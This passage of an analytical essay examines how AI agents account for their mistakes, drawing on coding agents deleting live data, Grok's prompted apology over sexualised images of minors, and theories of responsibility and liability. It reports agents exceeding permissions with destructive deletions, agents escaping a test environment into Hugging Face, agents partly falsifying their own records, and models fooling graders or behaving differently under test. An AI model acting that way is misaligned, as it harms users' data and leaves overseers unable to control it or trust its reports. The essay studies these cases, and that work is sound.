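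The idea is plausible, but the evidence is thin. DeepSeek corrected 5 of its 30 errors, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 35%, and that range includes most of the rates consistent with the other two models' results. The models also classified their own errors, so the difference in depth depends on the kind of self-explanation whose reliability is in question. A simpler explanation is that the 30 problems DeepSeek got wrong are probably among the hardest of the 500, and the weaker models might have failed to correct those too. A fairer test would compare the three models on problems that all of them missed.

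Li's design also leaves out correct answers, so a model that called every solution wrong would score 100% for detection. GPT-3.5's 82% may therefore partly reflect a tendency to call solutions wrong. In practice, nobody knows in advance which answers to recheck. If DeepSeek had rechecked all 500 of its answers, changing just six of the 470 correct ones to wrong answers would have outweighed its five corrections.

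Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They planted errors in models' chains of thought and found that a range of open-weight models often recovered within the same answer. Some models acknowledged the error, and others carried on from the correct value. This may not conflict with Li's results. The model would probably not have made the planted error itself, so the error clashes with the rest of what it computes, whereas a model's own misreading usually fits everything else it has written.

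Coding agents have an advantage over models doing maths problems because they get feedback from their environment, such as a failed test or an empty folder that should be full. But when the error is a deletion, they get that feedback only after the damage is done.

### What can carry a lesson forward

After Claude deleted William Baude's lecture notes, NDTV quoted a reader's comment, presumably a joke, that the important thing was that Claude had learned a lesson. Whether Claude did learn from the mistake depends on where the lesson could be stored.

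The model's admission stays in the context window for the rest of the session, and because the model continues from that text, careful behaviour becomes somewhat more likely. This influence ends with the session. The activations are gone, the weights are unchanged, and a new session doesn't include the old transcript unless some software supplies it. If Baude had given the same model the same job the next day, with the same files and instructions, the mistake would have been exactly as likely as it was the first time.

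Software can get around this by saving a note and loading it into the context window of later sessions. How much the note helps depends on the diagnosis. "Be more careful" gives the model almost nothing to act on, but "Before deleting a folder, check every level inside it for links to other places" might prevent another accident if links caused the last one. If the agent made up its explanation, the note will address the wrong cause. Even a good note is only text in the context window, which an agent can disregard, as the PocketOS agent did when it broke its rules, and it affects only the sessions that load it.

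Retraining changes the model's weights, so it can change the model's behavior for every user. But the developers have to hear about the accident, turn it into training examples, and check that the change has not made something else worse. The model can't do any of this from inside a conversation, so when it writes "I won't do this again", only the developers can make that true.

Confession training shows especially clearly that admitting misbehaviour is different from changing it. OpenAI gets honest confessions partly by not using them to penalise the behaviour they describe. The developers can still act on what they learn, for example by replacing a grader that the model has learned to fool. Barak and colleagues accept that confessions report misbehaviour rather than prevent it, and say they want to find other methods for improving the main answers.

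A company could test whether an agent has changed by rerunning the failed job many times, with and without the note or the new weights. If the agent deleted live files in 13% of runs without the change and 1% with it, it would have learned something, regardless of what it had written about the accident.

### The parts of an apology

An apology usually combines an admission with a promise to change, so people expect more of it than of a report. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on apologies by AI systems and draws on the much larger literature about apologies between people. It illustrates the parts of an apology with a waiter who spills coffee on a customer's book because he is looking at his phone. He acknowledges what he did and the harm it caused, and admits that it was careless. He then expresses regret, offers to replace the book, and promises to keep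 his phone away in future.

Harland and colleagues list twelve components. Some are about how the person apologizes, such as listening to the victim and showing concern. The last is demonstration, in which the waiter actually replaces the book and puts the phone away. Few real apologies contain all twelve, and a short one can be enough when the harm is obvious.

They find regret the hardest to define, and say they can't specify precisely what counts as regret in an apology. One common description is a wish to have decided differently so that things would have turned out differently, which makes regret similar to "I should have done better". Regret in this sense includes a claim about what would have happened otherwise, which a machine can sometimes get right, and a wish, which is much harder to establish.

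Harland and colleagues argue that to apologise properly, a system needs to be able to work out its fault, explain the cause and adapt its behaviour. It also needs to detect the failure, unless a user has already reported it. A system that can only write the words of an apology may do harm, because an apology can restore trust. Harland and colleagues cite a warning that people who trust a system too much come to rely on it in ways that put them at risk. A user who forgives an unchanged coding agent and restores its access takes the same risk as before but is less wary.

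### Two agents that reported the damage

The agent that deleted 48,218 files in September 2026 did better at admitting its error than at anything else. According to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, the agent found that the existing script could not refresh the test environment in place, so it wrote its own cleanup script. That script had a safeguard against following the shortcuts to the live files, but it protected only the top level, and the script deleted what was in the folders below.

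The half-working safeguard suggests a mistake rather than a knowing violation, since the agent had apparently given the danger some thought. The damage extended to the store where Git keeps old versions. TechRadar reports that Git could still list thousands of file names but could no longer recover the files' contents. The developer admitted that he had not been backing up his work properly.

According to TechRadar's headline, the agent apologised, but its "I broke something" message contains no apology. The message was probably still the most useful thing the agent could have written, because someone who has just lost files should stop using the disk before anything overwrites them.

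Baude's agent also began by plainly reporting the damage, and in the same message told him it had found one wrong page reference, 485 instead of 484. It didn't blame its own carelessness or say that he shouldn't have to clean up until he had sworn at it. A promise to stop being careless would have meant little, because nobody could turn a diagnosis of carelessness into a rule.

### Grok's apology and its refusal to apologise

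The most complete apology of the three came from Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X. In late December 2025, users asked it to undress people in photographs, and it complied even when the pictures showed minors. The Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk company bot apologizes for sharing sexualized images of children* (2026) quotes a post from Grok's account about an image of two young girls. The post says "I deeply regret" the incident, calls it a failure in safeguards, and says xAI is reviewing the matter to prevent future issues.

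Futurism's *Elon Musk After His Grok AI Did Disgusting Things to Literal Children* reports that a user had prompted the apology by asking Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note". On 2 January, the same account posted a refusal to apologise, which 512 Pixels' *Grok Gleefully Makes Heinous Content* reproduces. In it, Grok dismisses the image as "just pixels", tells people who are upset to log off, and ends with "Unapologetically, Grok". The article also cites Kyle Orland of Ars Technica, who noticed a request higher up in the thread for Grok to "issue a defiant non-apology". So the apology and the refusal each matched the prompt that produced it.

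| Part | 48,000 files | Baude's notes | Grok's apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Reported the damage unprompted | Listed the lost files unprompted, later blamed its carelessness | Described the image and called it a failure in safeguards |
| Regret | None quoted | Accepted that Baude was right to be angry | "I deeply regret", "I'm sorry" |
| Repair | None quoted | Suggested Dropbox | None |
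| Commitment | None quoted | None quoted | Said that xAI was reviewing |

Grok's post contains more of the parts than either agent's messages, but it deserves the least weight. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) criticises Reuters, CNBC and other outlets for reporting that Grok had apologised, and argues that a language model can't apologise because it only generates plausible text in response to prompts. User Mag's *is anyone going to take accountability* agrees, arguing that chatbots don't regret things or take responsibility.

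They are right about Grok's post, but the argument from prompts doesn't apply to every admission by an AI system. A statement is evidence of an error to the extent that the system would have been less likely to make it without the error. Anyone could have prompted Grok to write a heartfelt note about an image that never existed. The two agents reported their deletions without being asked for contrition, and presumably would not have reported them if the files had still been there. Their messages were therefore evidence of the deletions, whether or not anything in the systems amounted to regret.

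Grok's commitment was also about what someone else, xAI, would do. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) noted that xAI had not posted the apology and had been silent for days. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reported that when X did respond officially, it blamed the users who had written the prompts and did not apologize for how Grok worked. Readers who had taken Grok's post for a company statement would have believed in a review that xAI had not announced.

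xAI had shown six months earlier what a fuller apology looks like. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) describes the statement that followed, which xAI's staff wrote and posted from Grok's account. They apologised and traced the behaviour to an update that had been live for 16 hours. By removing instructions and running experiments, they had identified the lines responsible, including one that told Grok to reply to a post "just like a human". They deleted the outdated code and said they would publish the new instructions. People wrote this apology, and they could both test the cause and remove it.

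In January 2026, too, the changes came from the company. A New York Times article in a record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) reports that Grok produced more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January. On 8 January, X restricted image creation to paying users, and it later said nobody would be able to prompt Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. After that, Grok largely ignored such requests on X. But Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, and that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly.

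## Who answers for an AI system's mistake

Grok's account accepted blame and announced a review of its safeguards, but only xAI could have carried one out. The PocketOS agent also blamed itself for the deletion, but only people could compensate the car-rental firms or change how Railway handles deletions. The systems might still have been responsible in some sense, because philosophers use "responsible" to mean several different things.

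### Three senses of responsibility

*Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (Shoemaker, 2011) distinguishes three conceptions of responsibility. Conduct is attributable to a person if it expresses their character, as a cruel remark usually does. A person is answerable for conduct if others can sensibly demand their reasons for it. A person is accountable if others may sanction them for breaking a basic demand of their relationship, with anything from open resentment to punishment. A review of Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that someone may be responsible in one of these senses but not another.

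Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, replies that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She discusses two of Shoemaker's examples. In one, George gives his wife Martha carnations every anniversary, although she has hinted for years that she wants something else. In the other, he has affairs, and Martha swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks George is merely answerable for the carnations but accountable for the affairs. Smith thinks he is answerable for both because both reflect his judgement of what matters. She thinks Martha reacts more strongly to the affairs because they are worse. On her view, we are responsible for what it makes sense to ask us to justify. This excludes our height, because someone who asks why we are short can only be asking for a cause.

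On Smith's view, a machine that isn't answerable has no moral responsibility of any kind, though on Shoemaker's it might still have the kind that goes with character. A model that researchers have fine-tuned to write insecure code has a lasting tendency that explains many of its errors. But Smith points out that obsessive-compulsive disorder also explains much of what a person does, and we don't call someone a coward for staying indoors because of it. A model's tendency from training may be closer to a disorder than to a vice. Knowing about it would help a company decide whether to withdraw the model, but would not show that the model was at fault.

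Answerability is harder to judge. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises an argument that a machine asked why it did something could at best give a causal history, because it can't reason morally or justify itself. Language models seem to have almost the opposite problem. The PocketOS agent immediately cited rules and reasons, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a textbook justification for its sum, but neither gave a reliable causal history.

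Smith does not require people to have reflected on their reasons or to remember them, as long as they can fairly be expected to defend them. An agent could be in a similar position. If it stopped deleting the volume whenever the volume was labeled as holding live data, its conduct would depend on a relevant reason, and asking it for its reasons would make some sense. Smith would probably require more, since she has in mind a person's own evaluation of the reasons.

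Accountability also has a more practical definition that doesn't depend on resentment. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a paper about European government, defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens includes possible consequences because without them the actor is only providing information.

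The exchange between Crane and the agent had some of these features, since Crane asked, the agent explained, and Crane judged. But the agent had no obligation to explain, though its instructions and training may have made an explanation likely, and it is unclear what could count as a consequence for it. Closing the session or cancelling his subscription would not change the model. Anthropic could retrain the model, but a fine would fall on Anthropic. A company can meet all of Bovens's conditions, because it can owe an explanation and lose money or customers if the explanation is bad.

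### The responsibility gap

If the machine isn't accountable, it seems natural to turn to the people who built or used it. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that with learning machines this sometimes fails. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose among alternatives.
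2. With an ordinary machine, someone usually has this control. The operator has it while the machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the manual.
3. A learning machine changes its behaviour through contact with its surroundings, so the manufacturer can't predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
4. The operator often can't supervise it either, because it works too fast, has information that the operator lacks, or would cost too much to watch.
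5. So nobody has enough control over some of its actions, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for them.

Matthias adds that society can't realistically give up such machines, so the gap will widen. One of his examples is an elevator that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the algorithm will approach the best possible average waiting time, but could not have foreseen this wait.

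The third premise applies to a coding agent only in a modified form, because the agent's weights stay the same while it works. Nobody wrote the model's decision procedure, and its behaviour depends on the files and messages it reads, so Anthropic could not have predicted that its model would send that command to Railway on 24 April.

The first premise is more doubtful because it doesn't specify what people need to control. Matthias grants in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevator without proper warnings, but treats this as a separate point. For coding agents, it is the main issue. Nobody foresaw the PocketOS deletion, but the Replit case had shown nine months earlier that an agent could delete a production database.

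Matthias also argues that statistics don't help to assign responsibility, because even if 97% of elevators work almost perfectly, this is no guarantee against errors. But we often hold people responsible for risks whose outcome they couldn't predict. For example, we blame a driver for speeding past a school, even though the driver doesn't know whether a child will step into the road.

The fourth premise was false at PocketOS. Crane could be reached, and the 48-hour delay on deletions that Railway later added works without anyone having to keep up with the agent. The premise is more plausible for a company that runs thousands of agents overnight. But if such a company skips supervision only because it is too expensive, it has chosen to save the money and can answer for that choice.

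Some harms would still be nobody's fault. Matthias himself describes a technician who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, and says that society bears the loss in such cases. Accidents like this are not new, but they are more troubling when the same product can cause them repeatedly while its maker profits. That is a reason to require the maker to pay for them even if it did nothing wrong.

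Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argues that moral responsibility is dynamic and flexible enough to include new kinds of technology. People already correct, restrict and complain about AI systems much as they would a colleague, but these practices don't settle who should pay the rental firms for a lost Saturday. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* accepts that there are gaps and welcomes some of them, because handing a tragic choice to a machine can spare a person from having to make it. This argument has little bearing on the deleted database, since nobody at PocketOS faced a tragic choice.

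The philosopher Shannon Vallor and her colleagues propose designing systems that help people answer for what the systems do. Before a coding agent deletes a volume, for example, the software might show the user which volume the agent has picked and what evidence it has that the volume is safe to delete. A user who approves the deletion can then give her own reasons for it. The design could backfire if she has to approve 200 actions a day, because she will stop reading them and the company will be able to blame her for a mistake she had no real chance to catch.

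### Measuring responsibility and blame

Several people may have to answer for the same loss, and the Blog of the APA (2023) notes how difficult it is to justify giving each of them a percentage of the blame. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer an exact measure that uses structural causal models. The degree of responsibility of one factor for an outcome is

1 / (*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this factor. A factor that isn't a cause scores 0. Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. Five voters would have to switch sides, making it 6–5, before any one of the remaining votes could decide the result. Each voter therefore has a responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every vote for the winner is already decisive, and each of those voters scores 1.

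Chockler and Halpern's measure matches some ordinary judgements of responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people assigned responsibility to members of a group playing a counting game. The measure predicted these judgements better than two rival models did.

Now take a database loss like the one at PocketOS, with three causes: the agent's command, a key with too many permissions, and backups in the same volume as the data. If each factor is 1 when present and 0 when absent, then

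loss = command × broad key × badly placed backups

Nothing gets deleted without the command. The command fails if the key is narrower, and the company can restore the data if it has backups elsewhere. Changing any one factor prevents the loss, so *k* is 0 and each factor scores 1. The scores add up to 3, so they can't be shares of the blame. If two agents had instead sent the same command at the same moment, each command would score only 1/2, because the loss would depend on one only if the other were absent.

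The scores also depend on the choice of model, and lawyers for Cursor and Railway would presumably choose different ones. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Her throw scores 1/2 in a model that records only who threw, but 1 in a model that also records whose rock hit, unless we exclude the unlikely case in which Billy throws and misses.

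To separate the parties, we have to ask what each of them could have known. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the responsibility that an agent should expect its action to have, given its information beforehand:

blame = Σₛ P(*s*) × responsibility in situation *s*

The degree of blame is a sum over every situation *s* that the agent considers possible before it acts. In the paper's example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

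If the PocketOS agent had treated the chance that the volume held live data as 5%, its degree of blame relative to that estimate would be 0.05. If it had looked up the volume's ID first, it would have known that the data was live, and its degree of blame would be close to 1. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing its side effects. The doctor's blame is 0 relative to what he knew, but high relative to what he would have known if he had read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. A lawyer would urge the court to use the second standard, and Crane could argue the same about the agent.

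| Factor | Who could have changed it | What they knew or could have found out |
|---|---|---|
| The command | The agent, or Cursor by requiring approval | The agent could have looked up the volume or asked |
| The broad key | Crane, who created it, and Railway, which set its powers | Crane did not know it could delete; Railway did |
| The backups | Railway, which stored them there, and Crane, who could have kept others | Railway knew where they were; Crane's separate copy was three months old |

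On this evidence, Railway seems to have known the most about the dangerous arrangement, and the agent had the best chance to notice the danger that day. The formula could understate Railway's part. If agents wiped the data of one customer in 10,000 each year and Railway had 100,000 customers, it could expect ten such losses a year, but its degree of blame for each loss would be tiny.

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternative actions out of their measure, so an investigator can't use it to tell a mistake from a knowing violation. Making that distinction still requires the methods of model forensics.

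### What the law requires

A court often has to decide who pays for an AI system's mistake without establishing what happened inside the system. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard the case of Jake Moffatt, who had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the lower fare within 90 days, but it linked to a page on the airline's website that said the discount was not available after travel.

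Air Canada refused the refund and denied that it was liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected this argument. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. It ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

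The tribunal did not need to know why the chatbot had given the wrong answer. Air Canada had given customers the chatbot to use and had not taken enough care to make sure its answers were right. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the PocketOS case would be harder, because at least three companies supplied parts of the system and their contracts probably limit what they owe. But the Air Canada case shows that a company can be liable even if nobody can explain the machine's mistake.

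The European Union's AI Act adds duties to keep records and give explanations, mainly for systems it classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring or credit scoring. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply or use them to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 86 lets people ask the company that used such a system for a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. To qualify, they must be significantly affected by a decision based on the system and believe that it has harmed their health, safety or rights.

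The EU has postponed much of this. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act but depends on the same high-risk category, so it will probably have little effect before the end of 2027.

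A coding agent at a firm like PocketOS would probably fall outside the high-risk category. But the Act puts the duty to explain on the company, which Bovens's definition would also support. A company could still fulfill that duty poorly by passing on a plausible but unfaithful explanation from the system.

### Records that an investigator can use

*The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposes that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. The device would continuously record sensor readings and relevant internal states so that investigators could work out what the robot had done and why.

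Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what such a record should contain for a software agent. They sort the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors come from the agent's training, its standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or carry out an action properly. They use this last category without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind. At PocketOS, the key with too many permissions would be a contextual factor, and treating the volume as staging would be an error of understanding.

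Each group requires different evidence. Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep the inputs and outputs of every component, including the chain of thought, a history of changes to the system, and a record of each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. Incident reports should give the exact version of the model and, where possible, the random seeds, which determine the sampler's draws. With the seeds and the same model, an investigator could try to compute how a particular decision would have differed under other conditions.

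Much of this evidence is private or disappears quickly. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and had agreed with some customers to keep nothing. Public incident databases rely largely on news reports and voluntary submissions, which seldom include the logs. Developers have the best evidence, but Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they find.

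METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, called in 2026 for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). The call came after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible at least a week after the first signs of trouble.

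METR wants investigators to find out what motivated an agent, whether it tried to deceive people, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. It also wants them to check whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. The investigators themselves would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

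METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was a first, narrower attempt. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's planned fixes. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where the report notes it. The investigators admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings, but they would have had less reason to worry if they had a legal right of access.

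The same investigation found that agents had partly falsified some of their own records. An investigator therefore needs at least one record that the agent can't alter, preferably from a party with a different interest in the outcome. Railway's record of the deletion command is a good example because it came from outside the agent's session and matches what the agent told Crane. No outside party can produce a second copy of a model's reasoning. The developer can save the chain of thought as the model writes it, which protects it from later changes but doesn't help if the reasoning was incomplete from the start.

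### When the machine takes the blame

The Scientific American article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* warns that treating programs as agents may shift blame away from the people who make and use them. The clearest case so far is Grok's apology, which several news outlets reported while xAI stayed silent.

The PocketOS case supports the worry less. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway despite the agent's confession, since he had lost data and had good reason to look for someone who could compensate him. A reader with nothing at stake might well have blamed only the agent. Halpern (2014) notes in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that how we judge causes depends on what we consider normal. An agent that wipes a company's data in nine seconds is much stranger than a key with too many permissions, so people will tend to remember the agent as the cause.

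An agent can be right to say "It was my fault" without making anyone else less at fault. In the three-factor example, the agent's command, the key and the backups each have a responsibility of 1. The bigger problem with the PocketOS statement is that it left out the token, which Crane could have replaced that afternoon. A company that wants useful accounts from its agents could require them to report the permissions they used and the checks that were missing, as well as the rules they broke.

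## Whether an account of a mistake needs human-like understanding

An agent that reported the permissions it had used and the checks that were missing would give a better account than the one Crane received. Many people would still say it did not understand its own report. "Understand" can mean at least four things: grasping causes, recognizing norms as binding, caring about the outcome, and having conscious feelings.

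Someone who doesn't understand causes can't reliably explain a mistake or say what should have been done instead. Imagine a new employee who has noticed that people say "I should have checked the backup" after computer trouble, and who says it when the printer jams. If she says it after losing a database, it may be true, but only by luck. She could still accurately report what she did and cite the correct rule, because she can copy both from documents.

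Understanding a norm as binding takes more than knowing what it says. An anthropologist can explain which taboo a villager has broken without thinking that anyone ought to obey it. Similarly, an agent could say that the rules forbid what it did without treating them as a reason to act differently, as it would if it thought "I should not have done this".

An accountant who doesn't care about her client can still tell him what she entered on his tax return, why she entered it, what she should have entered and under which rule. She can also correct the return and pay the penalty. He may reasonably doubt that she is sorry, and he may worry about next year's return. Her lack of concern therefore affects only some of the ownership part of her account.

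Conscious feeling seems to matter least. If an AI lacks it, a claim such as "I feel terrible about this" is false, but little else in its account is false for that reason. A surgeon may feel nothing while describing an old mistake to trainees, and they can learn just as much from her. Older programs such as MYCIN and Meta-AQUA explained conclusions and errors without, as far as anyone knows, caring or feeling anything.

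### An argument that they come together

These examples are slightly unfair, because they borrow people who have all four kinds of understanding. The accountant cares about plenty of things, even if her client isn't one of them, and she presumably learned what "should" means by caring. A critic can use this to argue that a machine's "I should have" is empty:

1. To say "I should have" sincerely is to hold oneself to a norm.
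2. Holding oneself to a norm requires caring.
3. Machines do not care.
4. So a machine cannot sincerely say "I should have".

In *AI Chatbots Don't Care About Your Social Norms*, Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun defend a similar view. Browning works on the philosophy of AI, and LeCun won the Turing Award for his work on machine learning. They wrote the essay just after Microsoft and Google added chatbots to their search engines.

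They distinguish conforming to a norm from being bound by it. People conform partly because it makes them predictable to strangers. They are also bound by norms because others punish anyone who breaks one, for example by gossiping about him or refusing a second date. Children learn to feel shame when someone catches them in a lie, and when a person is caught in one lie, others question his whole character. People therefore choose their words carefully, because the stakes of speaking are high.

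Browning and LeCun write that a chatbot only predicts how a conversation will go. As a result, it usually follows our norms, but a small change to the prompt can make it produce a conspiracy theory. It has no reputation to defend and gains nothing by being honest. When it apologises for an error, it doesn't understand why, and it may apologise for a correct answer if the user says it was wrong.

### The lorry driver's regret

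An example from the philosopher Bernard Williams's "Moral Luck" seems to support the link between owning an action and caring about it. A lorry driver runs over a child who has darted into the road. *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (Sussman, 2014) describes the driver as sober, attentive and driving at a safe speed, yet Williams thinks we would expect him to feel something like self-reproach. Williams calls this feeling agent-regret. It is regret at having killed the child, so a bystander who regrets the death cannot share it.

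*Agent-Regret and the Social Practice of Moral Luck* points out that we tell a blameless person not to feel agent-regret, but think less of him if he doesn't. If the driver helped the family and took a safety course but felt no more than a passer-by would, most people would think something was missing. If what is missing is part of owning what one has done, a machine without feelings can't fully own a mistake either.

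Williams took the thought behind agent-regret to be roughly "how much better if it had been otherwise". *Reasons for Regret* argues that it is instead "how much better if I had done otherwise", which is very close to Pearl's sentence. On this view, someone who feels agent-regret treats the action as his own and takes a kind of responsibility for it, even if it was an accident.

But the lorry driver made no mistake. Swerving a second earlier might have saved the child, but, like the soccer robot's pass, it was the better choice only in hindsight. Agent-regret comes from having caused harm, whereas an account of a mistake is about a standard that someone failed to meet.

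If developers trained an AI agent to express regret after every loss, its users would find it harder to tell its mistakes from its bad luck. Agent-regret may be part of being a decent person without being part of an account of a mistake.

### Judging the sentence by what it does

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a way to discuss understanding without first deciding what a system feels. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) summarises his three "stances", or ways of explaining what something does. From the physical stance, we predict its behaviour from its material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we rely on what it is built to do, like a child who knows which buttons work the video recorder. From the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs and desires and predict that it will act sensibly on them.

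In their example, Mary stays in on Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a house. A complete description of her neurons that evening would be useless to a friend who wanted to know why she hadn't come out. Similarly, an engineer could describe the PocketOS deletion as electrical currents or sampled tokens. Crane would learn more from hearing that the agent believed the volume was for testing and wanted to fix a credential mismatch, if this description also predicted what the agent would do in other cases.

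Dennett holds that a system really has beliefs if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour, with nothing more required. Zerilli and colleagues don't go that far and treat beliefs and desires as useful summaries of something more complicated. Dennett doesn't count being a mechanism against a machine, because people are mechanisms too. He calls human beings "a sort of robot" in *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds* (1994).

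A functional view of "I should have", which fits well with Dennett's approach, focuses on what the sentence is for. People use it to identify a failure and avoid repeating it. A system achieves that purpose if it represents the norm, detects that it has broken the norm and changes its conduct as a result. Pearl similarly suggests that the sensation of free will serves a computational function.

*Agent-Regret, Finitude, and the Irrevocability of the Past* argues that regret can't be reduced to a disposition to deliberate better, because it also involves a painful awareness that one can't change the past. For example, a driver's regret over an accident isn't pointless even if he gives up driving and has no future trips to improve.

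This seems right about regret. A woman whose father died because of an agent's mistake may want someone to be sorry, and a lower error rate can't provide that. But engineers trying to prevent the next death can use a correct account whether or not its author feels pain.

### What it means to care

Even without the functional view, the critic's premises are open to doubt. A sincere "I should have" plausibly means holding oneself to a norm, but that commitment can be very limited. A father who plays chess only to please his daughter can sincerely say, "I should have castled." He accepts the standards of chess for the length of a game, though he would happily never play again. A coding agent could accept the standards of its job in a similarly limited way.

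Whether this requires caring depends on what "care" means. Browning and LeCun grant that "self-interested jerks" will tend to follow norms to avoid being shamed. Such people care about their reputations and may not care about the norm. "Care" could also mean giving the norm some weight against other goals, or feeling bad about breaking it.

| What "care" means | Does holding oneself to a norm require it? | Do current agents have it? |
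|---|---|---|
| Giving the norm weight against other goals | Yes | To some extent |
| Having something to lose by breaking it | Probably not, though it makes a promise easier to trust | Probably not, in the way people do |
| Feeling bad about breaking it | Doubtful | Nobody knows |

Researchers can measure how much weight an agent gives to a norm by making the norm harder to follow. Suppose an agent looks up a volume's ID before deleting the volume when the check takes one command, but skips the check when it takes ten. That agent gives the rule some weight, though less than the user would want. Kimi K2.5 often gave its ethical concerns enough weight to add them to the funding email. Caring in this sense is a matter of degree, and it is too strong to say flatly that machines don't care.

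Establishing whether a machine feels anything is much harder. The experiment with an injected pain state suggests that a model's failure to mention feelings is weak evidence that it has none. Its claims to have feelings are also weak evidence, because it was trained on so many similar claims by humans.

The argument works only if "caring" means the same thing in both premises. If it means giving weight to a norm, machines may have some of it. If it means feeling, machines may well lack it, but the critic still has to show that nobody can hold themselves to a norm without feeling.

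Browning and LeCun suggest that feeling might be necessary because conscience lets people respond quickly to anything inappropriate and predict how others will react. Perhaps a system without such emotions could follow a norm in familiar cases but would drop it as soon as the situation looked different. Researchers can test this by changing what the project files call live data. An agent that protects the data when it is called "production" but deletes it when it is called "main" has learned a phrase rather than the norm. Protecting the data across many such changes would weaken the argument from conscience.

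### Whether it could all be an act

A confidence trickster may repay three small loans on time so that his victim will trust him with a large one. Seen from outside, he knows he should repay on time, does so, and apologises if he is ever a day late. A critic of the functional view can argue that a machine might stage its reformed conduct in the same way, so behaviour alone can't show that it means what it says.

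The trickster understands the norm, since he couldn't fake honesty without knowing what an honest borrower would do. His act is good evidence of that kind of understanding but poor evidence that he is committed to the norm. An agent that faked remorse would likewise show that it understood which action its user would object to.

The functional view also requires that detecting the breach causes the change in conduct, so the right outward behaviour is not enough. A program that printed an apology after every deletion would not qualify, because the apology would appear whether or not the deletion broke a rule. An investigator can test for this causal link by changing the rule but not the deletion, or by altering the system's activations.

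She would still have trouble ruling out a system that behaved well only when it expected someone to check. The researchers who studied Kimi K2 Thinking's workaround, for example, could not rule out that it suspected a test. The objection is therefore a good reason to be cautious about any particular agent. It doesn't show that a sincere machine is impossible, since an employer must also judge by behaviour alone when an employee says he has changed.

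### Causes that people failed to notice

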